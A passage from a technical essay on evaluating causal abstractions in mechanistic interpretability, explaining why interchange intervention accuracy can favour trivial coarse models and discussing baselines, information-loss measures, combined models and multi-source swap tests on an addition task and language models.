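No intervention on the pixels therefore sets one count and leaves the other free. Beckers and Halpern can keep the model only by restricting it to interventions that set both counts at once. They replace the two counts with a single count of the black pixels in the two halves together, and this model passes the strong test. It contains less information about the picture, since the count is the same whether only the upper half is black or only the left half is. It passes because it has one variable to set, and we can always set it by fixing every pixel in both halves.

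*Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) explains why merging has this effect. When a high-level variable merges several detailed variables, an intervention on only some of them has no high-level counterpart, so the comparison leaves it out.

In the addition task with 1,000 inputs, we can test the two-part model on 1,000 ordinary runs, a million swaps of P alone, a million swaps of Q alone, and a billion swaps of both, in which each variable can come from its own source. Merging P and Q leaves only the ordinary runs and a million swaps, and dropping the merged variable leaves only the ordinary runs. The merge removes every swap that combines X + Y from one input with Z from another. Those swaps could show whether the network still stores the two values separately. A network that had already computed the full sum by this layer would fail them but pass all the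 remaining tests.

Beckers and Halpern also consider an extreme case of exact transformation, an older and looser definition of abstraction. If two unrelated causal models each have one fixed background setting, and the only intervention allowed is the one that does nothing, then each model is an exact transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern introduced stricter definitions, including strong abstraction, partly to exclude such cases. But strong abstraction requires counterparts only for the interventions that the high-level model has, so the requirement weakens as that model loses variables.

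### Fixed sites and imperfect scores

The guarantee for merged variables assumes that if we merge P and Q, the new variable's site contains both of the old sites. If the site stays fixed instead, a coarser model can score far lower. Suppose we keep only the site of P, which holds X + Y and nothing about Z. M_XY scores 100% there. If we align M_XYZ with the same site, a swap makes the network add the source's X + Y to the base's Z, while M_XYZ gives the source's full sum. The two agree only when base and source have the same Z, which happens for 10% of pairs.

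Pîslar and colleagues searched subspaces of the same sizes for all seven models, so composition alone doesn't explain why M_XYZ scored 100% in the middle layers of GPT-2 small.

A coarser model can also score lower than a finer one when scores are imperfect. Suppose we test the two-part model only on swaps of one variable at a time, and the network agrees with it on 60% of the million swaps of P and all the million swaps of Q. Its IIA is 80%. Dropping Q leaves a coarser model with an IIA of 60%, while dropping P instead raises IIA to 100%.

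With the sites adjusted as above, an exact coarsening gives the same answer as the finer model on every swap that both allow, so it fails only where the finer model fails. Coarsening therefore can't increase the number of failures, but it can increase the failure rate because it leaves fewer tests. Geiger and colleagues define IIA as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, so the ranking of two imperfect models may depend on which distribution the researcher chooses.

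A worst-case score would remove this exception. Beckers and colleagues measure approximation by the largest distance between the two models' results over all the interventions considered. If we measure that distance on the final answer, the largest error over some of the swaps can't exceed the largest error over all of them, so a worst-case score would never rank an exact coarsening below the model it came from.

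If we make the output coarser by merging some of its values and keep the same swaps, IIA can rise but not fall, because answers that agreed still agree and some that differed may now agree. For example, with (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 7) as the source, M_Z gives 10. A network that answers 9 disagrees with M_Z, but the two agree if we record only whether the answer exceeds 10.

### Choosing a model by IIA alone

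A low IIA at a well-chosen site is evidence against a high-level model, but a high IIA is a poor reason to prefer one model to another when one is a coarsening of the other. If the finer model is exact, its exact coarsenings also score 100%, so IIA doesn't reflect the additional structure that the finer model correctly describes. If the finer model is slightly wrong, M_XYZ scores higher than it on any accurate network, provided M_XYZ is aligned to a site that all the information passes through.

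If the list includes a trivial model at such a site, a researcher who picks the candidate with the highest IIA will therefore end up with a trivial model or a tie. Excluding M_XYZ doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining models can still differ in how many swaps they allow. To choose between them, the researcher needs a requirement that a model can fail when it is made coarser.

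## The requirement that intermediate variables vary and make a difference

A constant variable, or one that the output rule ignores, passes every swap at an inert site. An obvious remedy is to require that an intermediate variable take different values and that those values affect the output. This amounts to five conditions. Each example below, set in the addition task, meets the conditions before it and fails its own:

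1. The variable has more than one possible value. A constant P = 7 fails.
2. The test inputs produce more than one of those values. Suppose P records whether any of the three numbers exceeds 10. It could be "yes" or "no", but every input in the task gives "no".
3. Base and source often differ in the variable. If P records whether X, Y and Z are all equal, both values occur, but only 10 of the 1,000 inputs give "yes". Base and source then differ in P on 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98% of pairs, and every other swap replaces a value with the same value.
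4. Swapping the variable changes the predicted output. If P records whether X is prime, base and source differ in P on 48% of pairs, but the predicted answer never changes if the output rule ignores P.
5. The variable varies separately from other variables that could play its role. Suppose a researcher tests only inputs in which X = Y, such as (4, 4, 7). M_X, where P = X, meets all the other conditions, but M_Y predicts the same answer as M_X on all 10,000 pairs. The test can't show which of the two numbers the site holds.

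A researcher can check all five before running the network, because they involve only high-level variables and a list of pairs. All except the number of possible values depend on the pairs, so the same high-level model can meet them in one experiment and fail them in another.

### Surjectivity

Formal definitions of abstraction require the translation τ to be surjective, which means that every high-level state is the translation of at least one low-level state. This seems to cover part of the requirement that intermediate variables vary and make a difference.

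Beckers and Halpern introduced the surjectivity clause to prevent the opposite problem, a high-level model with too much detail. Their example adds a switch to a causal model. The original rules apply when the switch is at 1, and the variables follow arbitrary new rules when it is at 0. The translation always sets the switch to 1, so the new rules never apply. Under a looser definition, the model with the switch counts as a high-level description of the original, although it is more detailed. Surjectivity excludes it because no state of the original translates into a state with the switch at 0.

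The clause therefore limits what a high-level model can add, but it allows the model to contain very little information. If P has only one value, every state of the site translates into that value, and the translation is surjective. Xia and Bareinboim define a high-level variable's values by dividing the low-level values into groups, and their definition allows any number of groups, including one.

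Surjectivity also doesn't guarantee that the test inputs produce every value. Beckers and Halpern apply it to all settings of the low-level variables, including those that only an intervention can produce. If P records whether any number exceeds 10, surjectivity can hold even if the only activation patterns that translate into "yes" are ones that no input causes.

The version in *Causal Abstraction* is stricter when researchers use interchange interventions. Geiger and colleagues label only the states of a site that some input produces, so a surjective translation guarantees that at least one input produces each value. But a value may come from only one input in a thousand, and a sample of test pairs may not include that input. This version also sets no condition on the output, so a variable that records whether X is prime satisfies it even if nothing depends on that variable.

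### The do-nothing baseline

We can measure how much a set of pairs tests by leaving out the swap. The do-nothing baseline is the share of pairs on which the network's ordinary answer to the base already matches the answer the high-level model gives after the swap. Writing B for this baseline, to distinguish it from the base input b,

B = (1 / |D|) × Σ 1[ N_out(b) = H_out(b; P ← s) ]

If the network is accurate, B is the share of pairs on which the swap should leave the answer unchanged. B is 100% for a variable that is constant or ignored.

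If a yes/no variable is true on 5% of inputs, base and source differ in it on 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of pairs. If flipping the variable always flips the high-level model's output, the swap should change the output on those pairs and leave it unchanged on the other 90.5%. A site with no effect on the output therefore has an IIA of 90.5%, which looks like strong support for the model, although the site fails every swap that should change the answer.

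A corrected score removes this advantage:

corrected score = (IIA − B) / (1 − B)

The score is 1 for a perfect site, 0 for a site that does only as well as leaving the network alone, and negative for one that does worse. In the 5% case, an IIA of 95% becomes (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.47. If B is 100%, the formula divides zero by zero for an inert site, so a constant variable gets no score instead of a perfect one. This is correct because no pair in the set tests whether the network makes a change the model predicts.

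The correction matters little in the addition task, because the sum takes many values. Over all million pairs, B is 10% for M_X and 6.7% for M_XY. It matters much more when the output has only two values. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a small network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. The high-level model has two intermediate variables, each of which holds one input and has its own hidden neuron as a site. The network is right on all four inputs. Each variable has 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps in total. The network gives the predicted answer on 26 of them, an IIA of 81.25%.

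Only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the answer, because changing one input of an AND has no effect unless the other input is true. Doing nothing therefore scores 24 out of 32, or 75%. The corrected score is (0.8125 − 0.75) / 0.25 = 0.25.

The network's weights explain why the score is so low. After a swap, the network answers "true" only if base and source are both (true, true), in which case the swap replaces a value with itself. The network therefore fails all four swaps that should turn "false" into "true". It passes the four that should turn "true" into "false", but it also answers "false" on two swaps that should leave "true" in place. Geiger and colleagues write that a higher IIA gives researchers more license to reason about the high-level model instead of the network. An uncorrected 81% would give them too much license here. Geiger and colleagues then train the network on one swap,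 and this single update raises its IIA to 100%.

The corrected score still combines two kinds of failure. Let C be the success rate on swaps that should change the answer, and U the success rate on swaps that should not. For an accurate network,

corrected score = C − (B / (1 − B)) × (1 − U)

In the AND network, C is 4/8 and U is 22/24, so the score is 0.5 − 3 × (1/12) = 0.25. When the variable rarely differs, the second term dominates. In the 5% case, B / (1 − B) is about 9.5, so a site that makes every required change but also disturbs 5% of the other answers scores only 0.52. A site that makes about half of the required changes and disturbs no other answers scores almost the same. Reporting C and U separately is better because these two sites have quite different faults.

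### How researchers choose test pairs

Researchers can choose pairs on which doing nothing scores badly, instead of correcting the score afterwards. *MIB* warns that naive sampling can miss crucial settings. In its two-digit addition task, the variable of interest is whether the ones digits produce a carry. The carry differs in only about half of random pairs, so the benchmark also includes pairs in which it always differs. If the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71, the swap removes the carry, and the expected answer falls from 92 to 82. *MIB* also removes inputs that the network answers incorrectly, so that the baseline depends only on the choice of pairs.

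For RAVEL, a dataset of questions about the attributes of entities such as cities, *MIB* uses swaps of which half should change the answer and half should not. Swapping the continent associated with a city should change the answer to a question about its continent, but not to one about its language. An intervention that does nothing scores 50%, and so would a site that made every required change but got every other answer wrong.

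Muratore and Mathis build the same distinction into their training targets. For each base prompt, they record whether the variable matters to the question. If it does, the target is the variable's value in the source prompt. Otherwise, it is the value in the base prompt. They pair prompts at random within comparable groups, except that no prompt can be its own source. On *MIB*, their method performs about as well as one trained on curated pairs with the same amount of data and training. Careful pairing may therefore be less important for finding a site than for scoring it.

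Other researchers choose pairs so that every swap should change the answer. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. After "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to", the right continuation is "Anna". If the source repeats "Anna" instead, it is "Tom". Base and source differ only in the repeated name, and a swap succeeds only if the network then prefers the source's answer. The six language models tested are at least 98.9% accurate, so an intervention that changes nothing scores close to zero.

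Because the baseline is so low, the test can reject many proposed sites. He and colleagues found that, among the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, the smallest set that was enough to pass had three heads. In five models with the same architecture, differing only in their random seeds, exactly one pair was enough.

A low baseline also makes it easier to see where in a network a variable first appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses pairs of inputs with different correct next tokens and swaps the residual stream layer by layer. IIA is 0 at early layers, where the swap should fail, and rises to between 0.92 and 0.98 at the best layer in every model except the smallest, Pythia-70m, which reaches only 0.28. Pythia-70m's ordinary accuracy on the same pairs is 0.27, so its low IIA reflects poor performance on the task. An IIA of 1 may therefore be the wrong standard for an inaccurate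 network.

A change in the answer must also appear in the part of the output that the researcher scores. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) ask the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for the larger of two numbers. Qwen writes numbers one digit at a time, so with 31 and 38 its next token would be "3" whichever number it chose. They therefore use only pairs of two-digit numbers with different leading digits, which leaves about 90% of all pairs.

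Their swaps also show that a researcher has to know what the variable holds before deciding what counts as a change. When they insert activations from a run on (60, 10) into a run on (3, 10), the network answers 3, not 60. The activations carry the position of the larger number, so the expected answer is the base's number in that position. To measure the effect, Hindupur and colleagues use the difference L between the scores the network gives to the base's smaller and larger numbers:

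position recovery = (L_swap − L_base) / (L_source − L_base)

This measure has the same form as the corrected score, because it is 0 when the swap has no effect.

If the answer should become the source's answer on every chosen pair, a site that carries the network's entire state passes all of them. The pairs in RAVEL whose answer should stay the same can expose such a site, because swapping it would also bring in the source city's language. The swaps for M_XY in the addition task can expose it too, because the predicted answer equals the source's answer on only 10% of pairs. Pairs are therefore most useful when the predicted answer differs from both the base's answer and the source's.

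### Two inputs that are always equal

Even well-chosen swaps can't separate two variables that always have the same value. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, shows how this can lead to a false causal claim. Its detailed model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. An internal variable X₃ copies X₁, and the output copies X₃, so X₂ has no effect on the output. The post considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ are always equal.

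The high-level model is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before it. The post deliberately matches Y₁ with X₂, the input that does nothing, Y₂ with X₃, and Y₃ with the output. It considers three interventions: doing nothing, setting Y₂ to 0 and setting Y₂ to 1, with the same changes to X₃ in the detailed model. For example, on input (0, 0), setting X₃ to 1 gives an output of 1. This translates to the state (0, 1, 1), which the chain also produces when Y₁ is 0 and Y₂ is set to 1. The two models also match in the other five combinations of input and intervention. The chain therefore passes the exact test for abstraction even though it presents X₂ as the cause of the output.

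Surjectivity doesn't help here either. We can set X₂, X₃ and the output to any combination of values by hand, so every state of the chain has a counterpart in the detailed model.

The chain gives the right result when X₁ and X₂ are equal, but on (1, 0) it predicts 0, while the detailed model outputs 1. According to the post, the chain is inadequate even if X₁ and X₂ are equal on every input under consideration, because interpretability researchers want to know how a network works, partly so they can predict what it will do on new inputs.

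A commenter points out that any abstraction has this weakness. Given a finite set of inputs, one can always construct another detailed model that behaves the same on all of them but differently on a new one. The post's author agrees but says the main complaint is that the chain misrepresents the mechanism even on (0, 0) and (1, 1). Another suggestion in the discussion is to allow explanations that hold only on some inputs, provided they state the condition, here X₁ = X₂. The author replies that this condition makes the predictions right but doesn't make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

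The author has the stronger argument if the chain is meant to identify causes. Stating the condition tells a reader where the predictions hold, but "X₂ causes the output" is still false when the condition is met. If we set X₂ to 1 on the input (0, 0) and leave X₁ alone, the output stays at 0, but the chain predicts 1. The puzzle works only because the test excludes this intervention, which is the same as running the excluded input (0, 1).

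Beckers and Halpern describe the general problem that a test places few constraints on the high-level model if it allows few inputs or few interventions. To solve this, they require the models to match under every probability distribution over the possible background conditions, not just one chosen distribution. This solves the puzzle only if X₁ and X₂ differ in some of those conditions.

More pairs of the same kind wouldn't help. He and colleagues measure how much information each trial gives for distinguishing a mechanism from the closest alternative that would make a claim about it false. They prove that if this quantity is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim at a low error rate. It is zero here because a detailed model in which X₃ copies X₂ would give the same results in all six combinations. In one of their examples, recordings of activity in a network with two hidden units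 show only the product of the units' reliabilities. Setting one hidden unit once is enough to distinguish networks that looked identical in the recordings.

In the puzzle, one run on (1, 0) would do the same. Such a run may be harder with a language model. If two properties always occur together in ordinary text, a prompt that separates them may be so unusual that the network processes it differently. The post expresses doubt that there is an easy fix.

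### A copy of the output meets all five conditions

In M_XYZ, the inputs produce all 28 values of the sum P. Base and source differ in P on 94.5% of pairs, and the predicted answer changes on all of those pairs. M_XYZ has no other intermediate variable that could always vary together with P. P also varies separately from the quantities in the other six models. For example, (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1) have the same sum but different values of X + Y.

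The corrected score doesn't penalize M_XYZ. Its do-nothing baseline over all pairs is 5.5%, the lowest of the seven models, and its IIA of 100% gives a corrected score of 1. Changing the sum always changes the answer, so a requirement that variables make a difference favors the variable closest to the output.

Experiments on language models show the same pattern. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that swapping the entire state at the point where the network reads out its answer yields a score equal to the network's own accuracy on the source inputs, a median of 0.93 to 0.97 depending on the model. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), a variable for the output scores 0.985 to 0.995 in three versions of GPT-2, while an intermediate variable in the same algorithm scores 0.645 to 0.930.

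The five conditions are therefore necessary for a perfect score to be evidence about a variable, but they don't guarantee that the high-level model is informative. They exclude variables that are constant or don't affect the output, but not a variable that simply stores the answer. To exclude it, a researcher also has to measure how much the model describes of the steps before the answer.

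## Measuring how much a high-level model says

There are two main proposals for measuring how much of the computation a high-level model describes. Zennaro and colleagues measure how much of the detailed model we can recover from the high-level model. Pîslar and colleagues count the inputs that a high-level model explains without falling back on M_XYZ.

### Abstraction error and information loss

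Zennaro and colleagues start from abstraction error, written e, the largest gap that any intervention can produce between the two routes of the exact equation. Suppose someone sets a cause to the value x in the detailed model. Let μ(x) be the resulting distribution of the effect, let ν be the corresponding rule in the high-level model, and let α translate detailed values into high-level ones. Then

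e = max D( α(μ(x)), ν(α(x)) )

The maximum covers every intervention and every pair of cause and effect in the high-level model. D is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares two probability distributions p and q with their average m:

D(p, q) = √( ½ Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ Σ q ln(q/m) )

It is 0 if the distributions are identical, and about 0.83 if they have no outcome in common.

The detailed model in their example has three yes/no variables: environmental stress, smoking and lung cancer. If everyone smokes, 62% of people get cancer, and if nobody smokes, 12% do. A high-level model that drops stress and keeps these two percentages has e = 0. In an altered version, the percentages are 70% and 20%. The distance is then 0.060 when everyone smokes and 0.077 when nobody does, and e is the larger of the two, about 0.077.

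Minimizing e alone permits the collapse of all variables into a single value, so Zennaro and colleagues add a second quantity, information loss, written i. It uses the models' ordinary behavior, without interventions:

1. Take the distribution of the high-level model's variables.
2. Translate it back into the detailed model's terms. Where several detailed values share one high-level value, split the probability evenly among them. Do the same for the values of any variable that the high-level model drops.
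3. Measure the distance D between this reconstruction and the detailed model's actual distribution.

For the high-level model with e = 0, i is about 0.44. The combination of low stress, no smoking and no cancer has a probability of 57.6% in the detailed model but only 8.8% in the reconstruction.

Much of this loss comes from a mismatch in smoking rates, not from coarseness. In the detailed model 24% of people smoke, and in the high-level model 80% do. The abstraction error is unaffected by this difference because an intervention on smoking overrides people's usual behavior. When Zennaro and colleagues change the share of smokers in the high-level model to 20%, e stays at 0 and i falls to about 0.24. Nearly all of the remaining loss is unavoidable for a model without stress. Stress is high for 20% of people, but the even split makes it 50%, and this alone keeps i above 0.22.

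They then minimize the sum e + λi, where λ is a positive weight. This doesn't always penalize the collapsed model enough. Its information loss is about 0.37, so its sum is lower than that of the model with too many smokers for every λ, even though the latter describes the effect of smoking correctly. An even spread over all eight combinations happens to be closer to the true distribution than a more concentrated distribution for the wrong population. This particular problem shouldn't arise in a test on a neural network, because both models run on the same inputs and i depends only on what the high-level model merges or drops.

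### Choosing λ

The researcher has to choose λ, the amount of abstraction error they would accept in exchange for one unit less of information loss. Zennaro and colleagues give no rule for setting it, and experiments on the detailed model can't determine it, because it depends on what the high-level model is for. Someone who wants to predict what happens if people stop smoking needs a low abstraction error e, and so a small λ. Someone who wants to guess from a cancer diagnosis whether a patient smokes needs a low information loss i. That probability is 63% in the detailed model and 95% in the high-level model with too many smokers.

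A large λ can produce absurd results. Suppose we match smokers in the detailed model with nonsmokers in the high-level one, and cancer with no cancer. This brings the populations closer together, so i falls from 0.44 to 0.31, while e rises from 0 to 0.22. Once λ exceeds about 1.7, the reversed translation has a lower sum than the correct one.

If all the candidates have e = 0, every positive λ ranks them in the same order. A researcher comparing several exact models of an accurate network therefore doesn't need to choose a value for λ. But an identical copy of the network has e = 0 and i = 0, so it comes first whatever λ is.

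### Four measures for four uses

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, replace the single information loss with a family of measures that all use interventions. Let α⁺ translate from high-level to detailed values, again with an even split. There are then four ways to compare the models, depending on where one starts and where one needs the result:

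| Measure | Results compared | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | α∘μ and ν∘α | Both models feed the same coarse decision |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | μ and α⁺∘ν∘α | A cheap high-level model replaces part of a detailed calculation |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | ν and α∘μ∘α⁺ | A detailed model answers a high-level question more precisely |
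| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | α⁺∘ν and μ∘α⁺ | A high-level result has to agree with a detailed model after refinement |

IC is the abstraction error from the earlier paper. IIL is the strictest of the four, and ISIL is never larger than the others.

The choice of measure can change which high-level model an algorithm selects. In one experiment, the detailed model includes smoking, coughing, fatigue and car accidents, and the high-level model has only smoking and a yes/no health index that merges coughing with fatigue. The algorithm tries every way of merging the two symptoms, along with three candidate rules for the effect of smoking on the index. Minimizing IC gives an error of 0.029, but the resulting index groups people who have neither symptom with people who have both. Minimizing IIL gives a larger error, 0.160, but a more sensible index that separates people with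 both symptoms from everyone else.

Each solution is better at its own task. With the index chosen by IC, the two models agree to within one percentage point on how many people fall into each group, compared with gaps of about 9 and 12 points for the index chosen by IIL. If a laboratory feeds the index back into the detailed model to estimate the probability of a car accident, the index chosen by IIL is more accurate. The correct figures are 68% for nonsmokers and 77% for smokers. The index chosen by IIL gives 43% and 68%, and the one chosen by IC gives 26% and 34%.

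Zennaro and colleagues also let the user choose which pairs of cause and effect to evaluate. In a second experiment, a solution that minimized ISIL over a large set of pairs predicted the environment's effect on lung cancer less accurately than solutions fitted to a smaller, targeted set.

None of the four measures penalizes a copy, since all are zero when the high-level model is identical to the detailed one. IC and ISIL are also zero for the collapsed model. Zennaro and colleagues prove that IIL equals IC when the translation doesn't merge values of the effect. In the addition task the effect is the answer, and M_XYZ keeps all 28 possible answers, so its IIL is also zero unless the researcher also asks how well P predicts the layer's state.

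### Values and bits in the addition task

The simplest measure of what P contains is the number of values it can take. A better one is its entropy, the average amount of information one gains by learning its value:

H(P) = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum is over the values of P, and p is the probability of each value. Entropy is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 bits for a constant. We can compute the entropy of P for each high-level model by treating the 1,000 inputs as equally likely.

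To compute i as well, we use a detailed model that consists of the inputs, the state of one layer and the answer. We assume the layer is in a different state on every input. The high-level model keeps the inputs and the answer but replaces the layer's state with P.

| P holds | Possible values | Entropy (bits) | Bits left once the answer is known | Information loss i |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.830 |
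| X (M_X) | 10 | 3.32 | 3.00 | 0.816 |
| X + Y (M_XY) | 19 | 4.03 | 3.00 | 0.805 |
| X + Y + Z (M_XYZ) | 28 | 4.35 | 0 | 0.797 |
| X + Y, and Z separately | 190 | 7.35 | 3.00 | 0.668 |
| X, Y and Z separately | 1,000 | 9.97 | 5.61 | 0 |

The copy of the input ranks first by number of values, entropy and information loss. M_XYZ also ranks above M_X and M_XY on all three measures. A researcher who used any of them to break a tie between perfect scores would end up with a different trivial model, or the same one again.

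The ranking is correct about information, since a layer that stores three numbers without adding them holds more information about the input than a layer that has finished the sum. But computing a sum discards information, so a high-level model of the computation has to describe which distinctions between inputs the network drops and when. A measure that counts every dropped distinction as a loss will always give the highest score to a description of a layer where the network has not yet computed anything.

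Conditional entropy, the information in P that remains once the answer is known, solves part of the problem. It is zero for M_XYZ, because the answer determines P, and positive for M_X and M_XY. But it still ranks the copy highest, at 5.61 bits. It also can't separate M_X from M_XY, although only M_XY describes a completed addition. Entropy misses this difference because it depends only on how often each value occurs, and the addition is in the rule that computes P.

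A measure of content therefore also needs a measure of simplicity, such as a penalty for each possible value of P or for the length of the rules. The penalty alone would favor the constant model, so the researcher again has to weigh one measure against the other, unless they compare only models of similar complexity.

### Combined models and strength

Pîslar and colleagues measure content by counting inputs instead of bits. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, every model except M_XYZ fits only partly, so they use a combined model that divides the inputs into groups and applies a different high-level model to each. On any input, the intermediate variables of the unused models take an empty value.

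In one of the paper's illustrations, the combined model uses M_XY when X is at most 3, M_YZ when X is 4, 5 or 6, and M_XYZ when X is larger. This describes a network that adds in a different order depending on the size of the first number, X. The model does not specify the steps when X is greater than 6.

The strength of a combined model is the share of inputs outside that last group:

strength = 1 − (inputs assigned to the trivial model) / (all inputs)

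In the illustration, X is at most 6 on 600 of the 1,000 inputs, so the strength is 60%. The strength is 0% for M_XYZ alone and 100% for M_XY alone.

To build a combined model, they first test every pair of inputs under each candidate. A pair gets a weight of 1 if the network agrees with the candidate whichever of the two inputs is the base, 0.5 if it agrees in only one direction, and 0 if it agrees in neither. The average weight over a group of inputs is the candidate's IIA on that group. After choosing a minimum IIA, they run a greedy algorithm:

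1. For each candidate, sort the unassigned inputs by how well they agree with the others, best first.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order while the group's IIA stays at or above the minimum.
3. Keep the largest group found for any candidate, assign it to that candidate, and remove its inputs.
4. Repeat until no candidate can explain any of the remaining inputs, and send those to the trivial model.

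A small worked example has eight inputs and a minimum IIA of 0.4. One candidate model covers five of the inputs with an IIA of 0.45. The other falls below the minimum on every pair of the remaining three, so the trivial model covers those three and the strength is 5/8, or about 62%.

A greedy search can miss larger groups. *Bucketing the Good Apples*, which develops the same idea, notes that finding the largest group with no failed pairs is computationally hard in general. A strength obtained by greedy search is therefore a lower bound on the highest strength possible with the candidates.

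### The trade-off between strength and IIA

The minimum IIA has a similar role to λ. A higher minimum assigns more inputs to the trivial model, and a lower one allows more failures in the other groups. Pîslar and colleagues report strength at minimums of 100%, 95%, 90% and 80%.

For the addition task, they analyze layer 7, in the middle of the gradual transition. At high minimums, combining M_Z with either M_YZ or M_XZ explains more inputs than either model in the pair does alone, and combining all the candidates explains the most. This advantage disappears at a minimum of 80%.

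The Boolean task has 64 inputs, each an expression that joins two truth values with "and" or "or" and can negate either value, both, or the whole expression. At layer 10, when the minimum IIA is 100%, individual models explain at most half of the inputs. Combining the model for the first truth value with the model for that value after its own optional negation raises the share to 75%. Another combination explains 88% of the inputs, though each of its parts explains less than half. When the minimum is lowered to 80%, every individual model and every combination explains all the inputs.

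That last result gives little information about the network. Swapping the first truth value should change the answer on only a quarter of all pairs, because the value differs in half of the pairs and affects the answer in half of those. An intervention that does nothing therefore scores 75%, and an IIA of 80% is a corrected score of only 0.2. In the addition task, the do-nothing baseline for M_Z is 10%, so an IIA of 80% is a corrected score of 0.78. Strengths from different tasks are comparable only if the minimum IIA takes the baseline into account.

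The perfect scores also cover fewer swaps than they appear to, because the algorithm averages only over pairs within a group. If it divides the 1,000 addition inputs into two equal groups, half of the million swaps have their base in one group and their source in the other, and none of these count. *Bucketing the Good Apples* reports high IIA within groups and low IIA between them.

### Components that are almost trivial

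Strength depends on which component the researcher has labeled trivial, because an input counts as unexplained only if the combined model assigns it to that component. Suppose P holds X + Y + Z − 1 and the output rule adds 1. This model passes every swap that M_XYZ passes, for the same reason, and it has a strength of 100%. A model in which P copies the whole input also has a strength of 100%.

One candidate for the Boolean task is a milder case. Its P holds the value of the expression inside the brackets, and its output rule only applies the outer negation if there is one. On the 32 inputs without an outer negation, P is the answer. The model still has some content because it predicts that the network has yet to apply the negation, and a swap between expressions that differ in their outer negation can prove it wrong. But it describes much less of the remaining computation than a model whose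 P holds a single truth value, and both receive the same credit for each input under the strength measure.

Dividing the inputs can also make an informative model trivial. Suppose a researcher assigns the 100 addition inputs with Z = 5 to M_XY. The base and source always have the same Z, so M_XY and M_XYZ agree on all 10,000 pairs. If the researcher makes one such group for each value of Z and aligns P with the full state of a layer, any accurate network gives an IIA of 100% within every group. The combined model then has a strength of 100%, even though the experiment hasn't tested the order of the additions.

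*Bucketing the Good Apples* reports a similar case in a real language model. It looks for the part of Llama-3.1-8B that represents the language spoken in a city. The best site has an overall IIA of 14.3%. Grouping the inputs gives one group dominated by English-speaking cities and one dominated by Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But within each group, the base and source almost always have the same language, so the intervention rarely changes the expected answer. The paper treats this as a failure of the site, which separates a few large languages but doesn't represent language in general. The strength measure would still count the inputs in these groups as explained.

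Strength can also undervalue a useful hypothesis. In another experiment in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, GPT-2 small computes (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true or false. The starting hypothesis has only a variable for the answer, and its IIA at one early site is about 0.78. In most inputs in the group that fits, "A and B" is false, so the answer equals C, and a site that holds only C passes as if it held the answer. This hypothesis would get no credit for strength, but its failures outside the group show that it lacks a variable for "A and B". Adding that variable and repeating the procedure on it recovers the whole formula in two passes.

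Computing the conditional entropy of P separately within each group catches several of the empty cases. This entropy is zero for the sum minus 1 and for X + Y in a group where Z never changes, and it is close to zero for language among English-speaking cities. It would not catch the copy of the input, which needs a complexity penalty, and it can't show whether the network would also pass the swaps between groups.

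## Checking alignment at several granularities

A correct two-part model, a copy of the whole input and M_XYZ can all score 100% at the same layer. Neither the do-nothing baseline nor a measure of content reliably distinguishes them, but they behave differently when researchers split their variables into smaller ones. A network that adds three numbers has to build the sum from smaller quantities, which should have their own sites at some layer. Researchers can therefore test a coarse model and finer versions of it on the same network, and compare where each passes.

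### Splitting a variable into its parts

Suppose a researcher has aligned M_XYZ with the full state of a middle layer, where it can't fail. The refinement then goes as follows:

1. Write down the parts from which the algorithm computes the variable. One algorithm gets the sum from X + Y and Z.
2. Search for a separate site for each part, inside the site of the whole.
3. Swap each part alone, then swap both at once from different sources.
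4. Repeat the search with smaller sites, and at earlier and later layers.
5. Split the parts that have parts of their own. Here X + Y becomes X and Y.

Let the base be (1, 2, 3) and the two sources (4, 5, 7) and (2, 8, 10). Their ordinary answers are 6, 16 and 20.

| Values swapped into the base | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| X + Y from (4, 5, 7) | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Z from (2, 8, 10) | 3 + 10 = 13 |
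| X + Y from (4, 5, 7) and Z from (2, 8, 10) | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| X from (4, 5, 7) and Y from (2, 8, 10) | 4 + 8 + 3 = 15 |

None of the three inputs sums to 19. A site that carries the network's entire state can reproduce only one of the three runs, so it can't pass the simultaneous swap. This removes the advantage M_XYZ has with only one source.

DAS extends to several sources without much change. Let h(x) be a layer's activations on input x, and let R be the rotation. Π₁ and Π₂ keep the rotated coordinates that belong to the two sites, and Π₀ keeps the rest. With base b and sources s and t, the layer's new state is

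R⁻¹( Π₀R h(b) + Π₁R h(s) + Π₂R h(t) )

In the paper that introduced DAS, Geiger and colleagues compute an IIA for several variables at once by averaging the successes over every combination of a base and its sources.

After the simultaneous swap, only the Π₀ part, which is the rest of the layer, still comes from the base. The two-part model predicts an answer that doesn't depend on the base, so passing this test also shows that the Π₀ part doesn't affect the answer. Swapping one part at a time can't show this, because the unswapped part and the Π₀ part then both come from the base.

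Another variant tests the links between variables. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define recursive interchange interventions, in which the inserted value comes from a run that already contains a swap. Suppose X has a site at an early layer and X + Y has one at a later layer. The researcher runs (4, 5, 7) with X replaced by the 2 from (2, 8, 10), so X + Y should become 7. Inserting the later site's state into the base should then give 7 + 3 = 10. If the network outputs 12, the later site still holds 9, which means it doesn't get X from the early site.

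### Reading the passes and failures

A single score says little here. The evidence is in the combination of scores for the whole and its parts:

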